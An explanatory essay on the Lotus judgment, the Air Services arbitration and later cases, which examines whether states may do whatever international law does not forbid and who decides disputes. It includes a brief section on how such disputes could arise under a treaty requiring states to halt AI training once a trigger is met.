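# The Lotus principle and the Air Services arbitration: how states judge their own legal obligations

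## What international law leaves open, and who decides what it says

International law governs relations between states. No world parliament makes the rules, and no court can settle a dispute between two governments unless both have agreed to let it. Lawyers often cite two decisions for the view that this system leaves a great deal to each state. In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice decided a case between France and Turkey. In the Air Services award of 1978, three arbitrators ruled on a dispute between France and the United States over air routes. The text of the award is in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978).

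*Lotus* concerns what a state may do where no rule applies. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France objected that no rule of international law gave Turkish courts that power. *Air Services* concerns who decides what a rule requires when states disagree. In May 1978 French police surrounded a Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) jet at Orly airport in Paris and ordered it back to London with its passengers still aboard. France stopped the flight because it read a 1946 agreement as forbidding it, while the United States read the agreement as allowing it.

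What international law leaves open and who decides what it says are separate questions. Even if a state may do whatever no rule forbids, it can be wrong about whether a rule forbids a particular act, and its general freedom does not make it the judge of that. In the Pan Am dispute, the airline wanted to move its Paris passengers from a large aircraft to a smaller one in London. The 1946 agreement had provisions on such changes within France and the United States, but none on changes in a third country. That omission could be read as a gap where no rule applied, but France read the same text as prohibiting the change. States can therefore disagree even about whether the law has a gap, and someone has to decide that too.

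### Where obligations come from

Lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the treaty that governs the United Nations' main court. Under that article, the ICJ applies treaties, custom and general principles of law. It may also use past judgments and the writings of scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" of identifying the rules.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Custom is harder to identify. The Statute describes it as "a general practice accepted as law", which means that states must actually behave in a certain way, and must do so because they think the law requires it, not from habit or convenience. A customary rule needs no signature and generally binds every state, so a government that stays out of a treaty can still owe much the same duty under custom. In its July 2025 advisory opinion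 on climate change, for example, the ICJ found unanimously that the climate treaties oblige the states that joined them to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that customary law creates obligations as well, according to *The ICT Bulletin* (2025) from the Centre for International Law (CIL) in Singapore.

The rules on sources also determine how much authority *Lotus* and Air Services have. Under Article 59 of the Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case. *Lotus* therefore bound only France and Turkey, and the Air Services arbitrators had authority only over France and the United States. A government that cites either decision against a state outside the case is offering evidence of what the law is. That state can answer that the decision was wrong about the law, or that the law has changed since.

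A state breaches a treaty or customary obligation when its conduct falls short of what the obligation requires. It is then legally responsible and must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the injury. The standard statement of this law is the ILC Articles, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The climate opinion followed the same logic. *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), a summary for the US Congress by Sokol and Long, notes that the ICJ concluded that states may be responsible for failing to meet their climate obligations.

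A breach of international law dates from the moment a state's conduct departs from a rule, even if a court confirms it years later or never rules on it. Article 36 of the ICJ Statute separates disputes about the meaning of a treaty from disputes about the existence of a fact that would amount to a breach, since states can agree on what a treaty means and still disagree about what happened.

### Courts that need consent

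The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, created the Permanent Court after the First World War. The ICJ replaced it in 1946. Under the ICJ's Statute, disputes that older treaties refer to the Permanent Court now go to the ICJ. The ICJ has fifteen judges, each from a different country, and only states can be parties to its cases.

All 193 UN members are parties to the Statute, according to a 2025 UN budget document, but being a party does not by itself make a state subject to the ICJ's jurisdiction, meaning its power to hear and decide a case. That requires a separate act of consent, and *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny 2026) describes four ways of giving it. Two states can refer an existing dispute by special agreement, as France and Turkey did when they brought *Lotus* to the Permanent Court. A state can accept jurisdiction after another state has filed a case against it. A treaty can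 contain a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ. Or a state can declare in advance that it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. Lawyers call this last arrangement compulsory jurisdiction, which is slightly misleading because no state has to make the declaration.

Seventy-five states now accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, including Iceland, which joined in February 2026, as Karsu reports in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (2026). That is about 39 percent of the UN's members, but the figure overstates the court's reach. Shortly before Iceland's declaration, Penny found that 58 of the 74 existing declarations contained at least one substantive reservation, a term by which a state keeps certain disputes away from the ICJ. The United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council with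 a declaration, and Penny thinks it probably has no meaningful compulsory effect.

His main example is Canada, whose present terms resemble the British ones. Since 2023 Canada has required six months' written notice from any state that means to sue it, while keeping the right to change or withdraw its declaration at once. A Canadian government that received such a notice would have six months to block the suit by changing or withdrawing the declaration.

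Canada's earlier reservations show more clearly why governments do this. In 1970 it excluded disputes over coastal fishing and marine pollution. Pierre Trudeau, then prime minister, told the House of Commons that Canada would not litigate vital issues where the law was "either inadequate or non-existent". He believed the law had gaps and did not want a court to fill them. In 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fisheries enforcement in part of the north-west Atlantic. The next year its officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into a Canadian port. Spain sued, but the ICJ held that the reservation left it without jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether the boarding was lawful. Penny recalls that the judges in that case observed that states sometimes make reservations "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position". That is a good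 reason not to treat the absence of a ruling as a sign that a state was within its rights.

States that want a ruling without going to a standing court can set up a tribunal for a single dispute, which is called ad hoc arbitration. The parties sign an agreement, or *compromis*, in which they choose the arbitrators, frame the questions and set the timetable. France and the United States signed theirs on 11 July 1978. Each named one arbitrator, they agreed on a president, and they gave the tribunal until 10 December to answer. Arbitration remains in wide use. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), an organisation in The Hague that administers such proceedings, handled 251 cases in 2025, though not all of them were between states. As at the ICJ, both states must consent, so a tribunal cannot be formed if one government refuses to sign and no earlier treaty lets the other start the process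 alone.

### Binding and advisory rulings

A binding determination is a finding on law or fact that the states concerned must accept. The ICJ's judgments in disputes between states are binding. They cannot be appealed, and the UN Charter requires member states to comply with judgments in their own cases. An advisory opinion is the ICJ's answer to a legal question from a UN body such as the General Assembly, and it binds no state. Governments still take the procedure seriously. Sokol and Long report that 91 states and other entities filed statements on the climate question, more than in any earlier advisory proceeding.

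Arbitrators can give both binding and advisory answers in one document if the parties ask them to. France and the United States wanted a binding decision on whether Pan Am could change aircraft in London, but only an advisory report on whether the United States had the right to take the retaliatory measures it had begun against French airlines. The arbitrators read the air agreement as requiring both governments to use their best efforts to put even a non-binding opinion into effect. The award's best-known sentence, which says that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation", is in the advisory part, so quoting it as a binding holding, even between France and the United States, overstates its authority.

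States owe each other good faith whether or not a court is available. They must interpret and carry out their agreements honestly, without choosing a meaning just because it is convenient. The Air Services arbitrators found that the 1946 agreement clearly required good-faith efforts to negotiate on issues likely to cause controversy. They were tempted to go further and derive from good faith a general duty not to aggravate a dispute during talks, but they declined to turn that into a ban on retaliation during negotiations. Good faith rules out pretexts, but it does not help to choose between two honest readings of the same text, and the French and American readings may well both have been honest.

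### Acting before anyone can rule

A government can seldom wait for a ruling before it decides what to do. When the Pan Am jet landed on 3 May 1978, French officials could let the passengers off or send them back, and either choice implied a reading of the agreement. The arbitrators ruled seven months later, on 9 December. That was fast for international litigation, and it was possible because both governments had accepted arbitration within days and then agreed on a tight timetable. In the *Lotus* affair, a Turkish criminal court sentenced the French officer within seven weeks of the collision, and the Permanent Court ruled almost a year later.

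If a tribunal cannot start work until both sides agree on its terms, the wait has no fixed end. A rule that states must do nothing in the meantime would favour whichever side gained from delay, and it might also make governments warier of arbitration. The Air Services arbitrators called it perhaps regrettable that states keep a right to respond before a tribunal has the case, but added that the arrangement may be preferable because it makes arbitration easier for states to accept.

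When no one can yet rule on a dispute, a state can in practice act on its own reading of the law, but that does not make its reading correct. France and the United States held contradictory views of the same flight, and one agreement cannot have both allowed and forbidden it. If each government's opinion settled the matter, the arbitrators would have had nothing to decide. The rule stays the same however urgently a state has to guess at it. Turkey guessed correctly in 1926, and the Permanent Court found that its prosecution broke no rule. The arbitrators rejected France's 1978 reading by two votes to one, holding that the agreement allowed Pan Am to change aircraft in London so long as the flights formed one continuous service.

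### Halts that depend on a trigger

Governments could face the same difficulty under an agreement on artificial intelligence that includes a conditional halt. Such a halt lets the parties train or develop AI systems until a stated condition, called the trigger, is met, and then requires them to stop. The trigger might be a measured capability.

A state that had joined such an agreement could hardly argue that no rule applied to it, but it could easily argue that the trigger had not occurred. The parties might agree on the wording but disagree about a measurement, which is a dispute of fact, or they might accept the measurement but disagree about whether it was the kind the agreement covered. Much of the evidence would probably be held by the state that stood to lose most by stopping. The parties also could not count on the ICJ to decide. Neither China nor the United States, for instance,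 has a declaration accepting its compulsory jurisdiction, so an agreement between them would have to name another body to decide disputes or include a clause sending them to the ICJ. Without either provision, a government that suspected its rival of training past the trigger would have to choose, as the French officials at Orly did, between acting on its own reading and letting the other side proceed.

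## What the Court decided in the Lotus case

France and Turkey agreed on nearly all the facts of the *Lotus* case but disagreed about whether Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting it to try a French officer. Lawyers still read the judgment for what the Court wrote about that question.

### The collision and the trial

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* was heading for Constantinople (now Istanbul) when it collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The collision happened five or six nautical miles north of Cape Sigri, on the Aegean island of Lesbos. The collier broke in two and sank. The *Lotus* rescued ten people, but eight Turkish nationals died.

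The officer of the watch on the *Lotus* was Lieutenant Demons, a French citizen and the ship's first officer. According to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which based its account on both governments' statements, Turkish officials asked him to come ashore on 5 August to give evidence. They then arrested him without first telling the French consul-general. They also arrested Hassan Bey, the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*, who had survived. After the victims' families complained, the public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter. Nobody accused either man of causing the collision intentionally.

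Demons argued that the criminal court had no jurisdiction over him. The court rejected the objection, released him on bail after 39 days in custody, and on 15 September sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier sentence. The prosecutor appealed, which suspended the punishment.

France had protested from the start and wanted its own courts to take over the case. On 2 September, before Demons was sentenced, Turkey said it had no objection to sending the dispute to the Court in The Hague. France agreed four days later, and the two governments signed a special agreement on 12 October. In it they asked the Court whether Turkey, contrary to Article 15 of the 1923 Lausanne Convention, had "acted in conflict with the principles of international law" and, "if so, what principles". If it had, the Court was also to say what compensation Turkey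 owed Demons. The judges had to decide only whether a Turkish court could try him at all, not whether he had been negligent or whether the prosecutor had followed Turkish law.

### Permission or prohibition

Article 15 was part of the peace settlement that ended the Capitulations, the centuries-old arrangements under which foreign consuls, rather than Ottoman courts, had tried many foreigners in the Ottoman Empire. It provided that "the principles of international law" would govern questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties, except in matters of personal status, but it did not list those principles.

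France argued that the drafting history narrowed the phrase, because the British, French and Italian delegates had resisted a Turkish amendment giving Turkey's courts jurisdiction over some crimes committed in third countries. The Court replied that the text was clear enough to interpret without its drafting history. That history also supported both readings, since the drafters had dropped a version that limited Turkey's jurisdiction to crimes committed in Turkey. The judges therefore read Article 15 as referring to the general law that applies between all states.

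The two governments made opposite assumptions about that general law. France said that Turkey had to point to a permissive rule, some title to jurisdiction that international law recognised. Turkey said that it could exercise jurisdiction whenever this did not conflict with a principle of international law. The difference matters mainly when state practice is sparse or divided, because it can then decide which side loses.

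The special agreement already largely matched Turkey's framing. A court asked whether a state broke any principles, and which ones, will naturally look for a prohibition and answer no if it finds none. The Court's first argument relied on this wording. Lord Finlay, who dissented, thought this badly distorted the agreement's meaning. He read the agreement as asking only whether international law authorised the trial, without requiring France to produce a definite rule against what Turkey had done. His reading is possible, because the principle that Turkey broke could be the general one that a state's criminal law applies only within its borders. But someone would still have had to show that international law contained that principle.

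The wording of the agreement was enough to settle how the question should be put, but the Court added that the nature of international law led to the same formulation. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usages. It concluded, "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

Quotations often end there, but in the next sentence the Court said that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not use its power in any form on another state's territory without a permissive rule. So a state acting on another's territory must find permission, which is the starting point France wanted.

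The Court then turned to what a state does at home about events abroad. It found that international law did not generally prohibit states from applying their laws, or extending their courts' jurisdiction, to people and acts outside their territory. International law left them "a wide measure of discretion", which particular prohibitions limited in certain cases. Turkish police would have needed a rule allowing them to seize Demons in Marseille, but in the Court's view, a Turkish court sitting in Turkey could try him for something he did elsewhere unless a rule forbade it.

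Lawyers now use "enforcement jurisdiction" for the power to act physically or compel obedience, "prescriptive jurisdiction" for the power to make law for certain conduct, and "adjudicative jurisdiction" for the power to try cases. The judges did not use these names, but Csernus, in *Might contain traces of Lotus* (2023), counts the distinction among the judgment's most valuable contributions. Not everyone accepts his reading. He notes that another scholar, Staker, doubts the Court meant to say that states can generally make law for conduct abroad, and calls that interpretation of *Lotus* a "tiresome and oddly persistent fallacy".

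The judges had a practical reason for rejecting France's theory in general. Article 15 covered civil cases too, and courts would often be unable to act if they had to cite a universally accepted rule before hearing a case with a foreign element. The judges were cautious about criminal jurisdiction, which lies closer to the core of state power, and asked whether a different principle might govern it.

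### How both theories led to the same inquiry

The Court assumed for the sake of argument that, as France claimed, criminal law was territorial and every exception needed a permissive rule. Without a treaty, only custom could have established that system. France would therefore have to prove first that a custom restricted states' freedom in criminal matters, and then that it covered a case like this one.

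The judges added that only close precedents could settle the matter. If state practice showed that the flag state, the country whose flag a ship flies, did not have exclusive jurisdiction over collisions at sea, that would be equivalent to a special permission for Turkey. So whichever theory it adopted, the Court had to determine whether international law prohibited this prosecution.

The argument depends on a premise that the dissenters rejected, that the territorial limit on criminal law is a custom France had to prove. Loder argued in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* (1927) that the limit follows directly from the independence of states rather than from custom, because a country's criminal law cannot bind foreigners in places where that country has no authority. On that view, the limit does not depend on state practice, and Turkey would have needed an exception. The two theories therefore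 agree only if one accepts the Court's account of where international rules come from.

### The search for a prohibition

One of France's three arguments for a rule against the prosecution was that a state may not punish a foreigner for an offence abroad merely because the victim was its national. The Court declined to decide whether that was correct, because Turkey could rely on more than the victims' nationality. The alleged negligence took place on the *Lotus*, but its effects occurred on the *Boz-Kourt*, and the Court treated a ship on the high seas as equivalent to the territory of its flag state. Many national courts, including French ones, already regarded an offence as committed at home if its effects occurred there, and the judges knew of no government that had protested. They found no rule requiring Turkey to consider only where Demons was at the time of the offence.

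France also argued that the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over everything that happens on a merchant ship on the high seas. The Court agreed that ships there are "subject to no authority except that of the State whose flag they fly", and that it would have been unlawful for a warship to send an officer aboard the *Lotus* to take evidence after the collision. But it held that a ship could not have more protection than land. A state may sometimes prosecute at home for acts that began in another state's territory and took effect in its own, so it may do the same when the acts began on a foreign ship.

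France could still have won by proving a customary rule that went further. The judges reviewed writers, treaties and past cases and found the evidence insufficient. Nearly all writers taught that ships at sea fall under their flag state alone, but most seemed to mean only that a ship is like territory. Treaties on the slave trade, submarine cables and fisheries reserved prosecutions to the flag state, but they dealt with policing at sea and with offences that involved a single ship.

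Finally, France argued that collisions had their own rule. Criminal prosecutions after collisions were rare outside the flag state's courts, and France took this as tacit agreement that other states could not prosecute. The Court answered that even if states had often refrained from prosecuting, this could amount to custom only if they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain".

The few decisions on record did not show such a duty. After the Italian steamer *Ortigia* and the French *Oncle-Joseph* collided in 1880, Italian courts convicted the French captain, and a French court later refused to enforce the judgment. In 1912 a tender towed by the German steamer *Ekbatana* sank a Belgian lightship, and a Belgian court tried the German captain. But in the *Franconia* case of 1877, where a German ship had sunk a British one, an English court held that it had no jurisdiction over the German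 captain. Because national courts were divided, the Court gave more weight to what governments had done. Neither France in 1880 nor Germany in 1912 appeared to have protested.

The Court concluded that both countries had jurisdiction over the whole incident, because the negligence on one ship and the deaths on the other formed a single offence that could not exist without both elements. It held that Turkey had broken no principle of international law, so it did not need to decide on compensation.

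### Whether the famous passage was needed

Csernus calls the passage on restrictions an *obiter dictum*, a remark that the result of a judgment does not depend on. The text largely supports him, and Turkey would still have won without the passage. The special agreement alone would have led the judges to look for a violated principle, and they wrote that France's theory led to the same inquiry. Once they had placed the effects of the offence on a Turkish ship, Turkey could also claim that the offence had occurred on its own territory. Territory was the only ground for criminal jurisdiction that nobody in the case disputed, and the Court observed that it could also justify the prosecution.

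The passage would have mattered more if the Court had not placed the offence on the *Boz-Kourt*, as Nyholm's dissent shows. He thought Turkey had not proved that the victims died on board and not in the water, so he set aside the comparison of the ship with territory. He then found, much as the majority had, that the law on collisions was unsettled. The majority concluded from this that Turkey was free to act, but Nyholm started from the territorial principle, which he considered firmly established. He therefore found that Turkey had no exception to rely on and had acted unlawfully.

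The judges also seem to have treated the passage as part of their reasoning, since their conclusion returns to it and describes Turkey as acting under "the discretion which international law leaves to every sovereign State". Csernus argues that the passage conflicts with the holding, because the ban on exercising power abroad comes immediately after it. That seems too strong, since a court can refuse to presume restrictions and still find that one exists. The judges described this ban as a restriction that international law does impose.

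### Six votes to six

Twelve judges heard the case and divided equally, so President Max Huber's casting vote decided it. The official print, the Permanent Court of International Justice's *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), lists all twelve, six of whom wrote dissents. The majority was therefore Huber, de Bustamante, Oda, Anzilotti, Pessôa and Feïzi-Daïmbey, Turkey's national judge.

The ruling on collisions had more support than the split suggests. John Bassett Moore, the American judge, agreed with the majority that no rule reserved such prosecutions to the flag state. By his count, the judges accepted that point by seven votes to five. He dissented only because of Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code, which let Turkey punish a foreigner for certain offences abroad against a Turk if it later arrested him in Turkey. The majority declined to rule on Article 6. They said that if the Turkish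 court had relied on the wrong provision, that was a matter for Turkish law, because another provision might have supported the same trial.

Moore thought Article 6 was part of the case and contrary to international law. He wrote that if every traveller carried his own country's criminal law with him for protection, someone living in a great commercial city might come under several foreign codes within an hour. But he had no such objection where the harm occurred on a Turkish ship. He reached this conclusion by what he called a somewhat independent course of reasoning, so his vote does not clearly support the majority's passage on restrictions.

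Loder, a former president of the Court, attacked the whole approach. He summed up Turkey's defence as the claim that "everything which is not prohibited is permitted", meaning that states may do anything that no treaty or custom forbids. He complained that the Court had accepted this claim. Csernus points out that the slogan was Loder's description of Turkey's case and is broader than what the majority wrote. The majority refused to presume restrictions, but named one in the next sentence.

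Loder also denied that the offence had happened on the *Boz-Kourt*. He argued that an act occurs where the person doing it is, and that placing it where its effects occur is a legal fiction. He would allow the fiction for someone who fires across a border or posts a bomb, because that person intends harm in the other place. But Demons had meant no harm to anyone, and he was bound by French navigation rules, which Loder thought French authorities should apply.

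Moore gave the best reply to this in his opinion. He described a man who fires across a boundary and kills someone, and is then found negligent by a jury. If jurisdiction depended on intention, the court where the victim died would have to release him, although it could have tried him for murder. Moore added the case of a bomber whose victim unexpectedly crosses a border before the explosion. He argued that intention affects how serious a crime is and has little to do with where it took place.

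Weiss, a French jurist and the Court's vice-president, disagreed in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Weiss* (1927) with Turkey's view that sovereignty is unlimited until a rule restricts it. For him, sovereignty in criminal matters was "founded upon and limited by the territory" that a state controls. No state has territory on the high seas, so the law of the flag applies there, and he saw no reason to make an exception for collisions. Like Nyholm, he also doubted that the victims had died on board, since they could equally have died at the bottom of the sea.

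Lord Finlay objected that the Court had turned a metaphor into a rule by treating ships as territory. A ship, he wrote, "is a movable chattel, it is not a place". The treatment of ships as territory is probably the weakest point in the majority's reasoning. Csernus notes that the idea has since fallen into disrepute, but thinks it is still useful for one narrow purpose, deciding which courts may try an offence that begins on one ship and ends on another.

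Altamira, the remaining dissenter, feared that it would be hard to prevent readers from taking the judgment "beyond its underlying intention", whatever provisos the Court added.

### How treaties changed the rule on collisions

The Court referred in its judgment to efforts in Europe and America to draft conventions that would limit states' discretion and prevent overlapping claims to jurisdiction. States eventually agreed on such limits for collisions at sea. The ruling alarmed seafarers, Csernus writes, because it meant an officer might face prosecution in more than one country for the same accident, and a long campaign followed. States changed the rule in a convention signed in Brussels in 1952, repeated the change in the 1958 High Seas Convention, and put it in its present form in Article 97 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS).

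Article 97 applies to a collision "or any other incident of navigation" on the high seas. Only the flag state or the accused's state of nationality may bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the master or anyone else serving on the ship. Demons was a French officer on a French ship, so under this rule only France could have prosecuted him. Between states that accept the rule, a prosecution like Turkey's would now be unlawful.

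Csernus calls Article 97 a carve-out, which is more exact than saying, as textbooks often do, that these treaties overruled *Lotus*. The treaties supplied the specific prohibition that the judges had looked for and not found in 1927. They did not adopt France's broader theory that a state must always show permission before it tries a foreigner for something done elsewhere. They also left open what happens when one ship harms another in a way unrelated to navigation.

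### Norstar and Enrica Lexie

Two international tribunals returned to *Lotus* within about a year of each other. One case concerned the *Norstar*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker that supplied fuel to large yachts off France, Italy and Spain from 1994 to 1998. Italian prosecutors suspected tax evasion and fuel smuggling. In August 1998 they ordered the ship's seizure, and Spanish authorities seized it at Italy's request in the port of Palma de Mallorca. An Italian court later acquitted everyone involved. Panama sued Italy before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes under UNCLOS.

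In ITLOS's *M/V "Norstar"* (2019), Italy's main defence was that the arrest had taken place in port, where freedom of navigation on the high seas does not apply. The majority rejected this, holding that the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction bars other states both from boarding foreign ships on the high seas and from extending their criminal laws to those ships' lawful activities there. Italy would have been in breach even if it had never enforced its law at sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Delineating the Exclusivity of Flag State Jurisdiction on the High Seas* (2019) gives the vote as fifteen to seven and describes the case as the first in which an international tribunal had to apply the UNCLOS article on freedom of the high seas directly.

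To support this reading, the majority quoted the lines from *Lotus* that place ships at sea under the authority of their flag state alone. They omitted a passage shortly afterwards in which the Permanent Court said that a state may still, in its own territory, exercise jurisdiction over acts on board a foreign ship. Csernus argues that this distorts the original, and a comparison of the two texts supports him. The majority used *Lotus* as authority for something close to the rule that France had failed to prove in 1927. Their conclusion may still be right, because Article 92 of UNCLOS expressly gives flag states "exclusive jurisdiction", but in that case its basis is the treaty, and *Lotus* adds little support.

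Seven judges dissented. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (2019), Cot, Pawlak and colleagues disputed that Italy had violated freedom of navigation. The two sides may have disagreed less than the vote suggests. Honniball (2019) notes that the dissenters accepted that the same UNCLOS article protects ships from foreign laws that have no legal basis. Sugiura (2026) likewise argues, against the prevailing view, that the two opinions share an understanding of the rules. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what Italy had prosecuted. Italy maintained that it was pursuing tax evasion and smuggling on its own territory, but the majority found that it had also treated the refuelling at sea as a crime.

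These fine distinctions are unnecessary when a state stops a foreign ship by force. The Baltic Exchange reports that in 2026 an ITLOS chamber found unanimously for the Marshall Islands against Equatorial Guinea, which had intercepted a Marshall Islands vessel in waters off São Tomé and Príncipe in 2022, made it change course and detained it. That result was to be expected from the Permanent Court's example of the warship's officer.

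The facts of *Enrica Lexie* were much closer to those of 1926. On 15 February 2012, about 20.5 nautical miles off the coast of India, two Italian marines guarding the Italian tanker *Enrica Lexie* fired at an Indian fishing boat, the *St. Antony*, and killed two fishermen (Schatz, 2020, *Incidental jurisdiction in the award in “The ‘Enrica Lexie’ Incident”*). India began criminal proceedings against the marines. Italy objected, and the dispute went to an arbitral tribunal under UNCLOS.

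Italy relied on Article 97, the collision rule, among other provisions, but the tribunal found that India had not breached it, according to Schoenberger in *PCA Releases Award in Enrica Lexie Incident Case* (2020). The arbitrators then reasoned much as the Permanent Court had. The offence had begun on an Italian ship and ended on an Indian one, so both countries had jurisdiction. The arbitrators also quoted the same lines from *Lotus* as the *Norstar* majority, again without the qualification, and endorsed that majority's broad view of the flag state's rights. But their decision on who could try the marines followed the part of *Lotus* they had left out. In Csernus's view, the decision confirms that the 1927 ruling still governs incidents outside Article 97.

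The tribunal held that the marines, as serving members of Italy's navy, had immunity from Indian criminal courts. After the tribunal published its decision in July 2020, ORF, an Indian think tank, reported that India had to stop the prosecution and Italy had to compensate India for interfering with the fishing boat's freedom of navigation. India had jurisdiction under the reasoning that had favoured Turkey, but a separate rule on immunity prevented it from using that jurisdiction.

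## Whether states may do whatever international law does not forbid

In 1927 the Permanent Court wrote that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Lawyers have since turned that sentence into the Lotus principle, a general doctrine that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. Some law teachers present it as the basic rule of international law, while other scholars argue that courts have already abandoned it. Serdy (2026), a former government official who defends the judgment, writes that supporting it often feels close to "socially unacceptable" among international lawyers.

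He thinks much of this hostility is misdirected. The case was decided on a narrower rule about who may prosecute after a collision at sea. One can accept that rule, and think that Turkey deserved to win, without believing that states may do everything the law does not forbid, so the principle needs its own defence.

### The argument from consent

In its traditional form, the principle rests on the premise that international law binds a state only through rules to which that state has consented. If the state has consented to no rule against an act, the act is lawful.

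The claim about consent comes from nineteenth-century legal theory, as Vöhringer explains in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law* (2021). By the end of that century most writers had abandoned natural law and treated state sovereignty as a fact that existed before any law. The English philosopher John Austin had concluded that international law was not properly law, because nobody stood above sovereign states to impose it. Georg Jellinek and other German thinkers answered that states could bind themselves by their own will. If a state can acquire obligations only in this way, it stays free until it wills a restriction, and the Lotus principle follows. Dionisio Anzilotti, who drafted the 1927 judgment, and President Huber both held views of this kind.

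Few international lawyers would now accept the claim about consent without heavy qualification, partly because of customary law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the ICJ considered whether a treaty's method of dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The judges found that the method had not become customary law, but they accepted that a customary rule would have bound West Germany without its specific assent. A state can sometimes escape a customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming, but Vöhringer doubts that many governments have the resources to notice and challenge every emerging rule in time.

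Some rules bind states that never agreed to them. The ban on torture is a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside even by treaty. It binds even a government that never joined the convention against torture or otherwise supported the ban. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on all UN members, including those without a seat on the Council, as it did on counter-terrorism in 2001.

A defender of consent can reply that every UN member, by agreeing to the Charter, agreed in advance to the Council's decisions. That is correct as formal law, but a state that has agreed to a procedure for making rules can no longer claim to be free of a rule merely because it never agreed to that particular one. Consent also cannot explain why a promise still binds a government that has changed its mind. At least one rule, that states must keep their agreements, has to hold whether or not a state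 still consents to it.

The 1927 Lotus judgment traced customary law to usages that states generally accept. A usage can be generally accepted even if the accused state never accepted it, so the judgment does not support the argument that a state is bound only by rules it has accepted.

Vöhringer therefore drops the claim about consent and keeps only the presumption that a state's conduct is lawful unless it breaks a prohibition, which may come from any recognised source. A government that tortures prisoners starts with this presumption, as any other government does, but loses it once someone identifies the peremptory norm against torture. He concedes that some readers may think too little of the original idea remains to justify the name.

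If consent no longer supports the presumption that states are free to act where international law has no rule, the presumption needs another justification. Vöhringer offers a practical one. If states needed positive authorisation for everything they did, governments facing an unexpected pandemic would have to wait for a new rule before taking emergency measures, and international institutions would probably be too weak to act in their place.

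This is a good argument against requiring authorisation for everything, but a less persuasive defence of the full principle, because an act that no rule yet covers may cause an emergency as easily as end one.

### Deciding that no rule applies

The traditional argument also assumes that someone can establish that no rule covers the act. Kolb's *Les coordonnées juridiques du principe du Lotus* (2025) examines how the principle works, including when international law can be said to contain no prohibition. That depends largely on how general a rule can be and still count. For example, the rule against attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians applies even to weapons invented after states accepted it. A lawyer who looks only for rules that name the weapon will miss this one and report a gap.

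A dispute about whether the law has a gap is often a dispute about how to interpret the surrounding rules. In the Pan Am case, for example, the dispute was over how to interpret the treaty's silence on changes of aircraft. True gaps are also becoming rarer as the number of rules grows. In Vöhringer's view, this means the presumption matters less often but is still valid where gaps remain.

### Permission and silence

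An act that no rule forbids can be lawful in two senses. Legal theorists speak of a strong permission when a rule expressly allows the act and a weak permission when nothing prohibits it, a distinction Kolb also discusses. The law of the sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through a state's coastal waters. This right is a strong permission, and it comes with a duty on the coastal state not to hamper the ships. A state that enlarges its army where no treaty limits it has only a weak permission, so its neighbours may lawfully respond by enlarging their own armies or ending their voluntary aid to it.

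The absence of a prohibition is easily confused with a positive right because the act is lawful either way. Serdy warns that a lawyer who confuses them may then treat the right as absolute and ignore other rules that the conduct breaks. If no rule forbids a state to build a chemical plant near its border, that does not excuse poisoning a river that flows into the next country. Serdy adds that nothing in *Lotus* supports the contrary view.

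The ICJ relied on the distinction between the absence of a prohibition and a right to act in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, whose leaders had declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. The UN General Assembly asked whether the declaration was in accordance with international law, and the judges took this to mean only whether any rule prohibited it. They contrasted this with the question before the Supreme Court of Canada in 1998, which was whether Quebec had a right to secede. They concluded that the declaration had not violated general international law because it contained no applicable prohibition. They expressly left open whether Kosovo was entitled to declare independence.

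Judge Bruno Simma criticised this approach in a declaration attached to the opinion. He said it recalled nineteenth-century positivism and deferred too much to state consent. He argued that the Court treated everything the law does not prohibit as equally lawful, and so ignored the difference between conduct that is merely tolerated under the law and conduct that is permissible or even desirable. His criticism is fair in that the Court told the General Assembly very little, but it does not show that any rule prohibited the declaration of independence.

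Peters (2011), in *Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?*, thinks the Court reached the right result by a method that was not fully satisfactory. Many states had invoked the Lotus principle in the proceedings, and she examines whether it applied. This is doubtful because the 1927 passage presumes the freedom of independent states, and the people who declared Kosovo's independence did not yet represent one. The Court also did not need the principle to reach its conclusion. It only had to find that existing rules did not cover declarations of this kind. Peters would add procedural requirements for lawful secession, which she considers compatible with the opinion.

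### Reading treaty limits narrowly

Lawyers sometimes connect the Lotus principle with an older maxim, *in dubio mitius*, under which an unclear treaty term should be read in the way that least limits a state's sovereignty. But the Lotus principle concerns whether a state has an obligation at all, while the maxim concerns how far an obligation extends once the state has accepted it, so someone can agree with the principle and reject the maxim.

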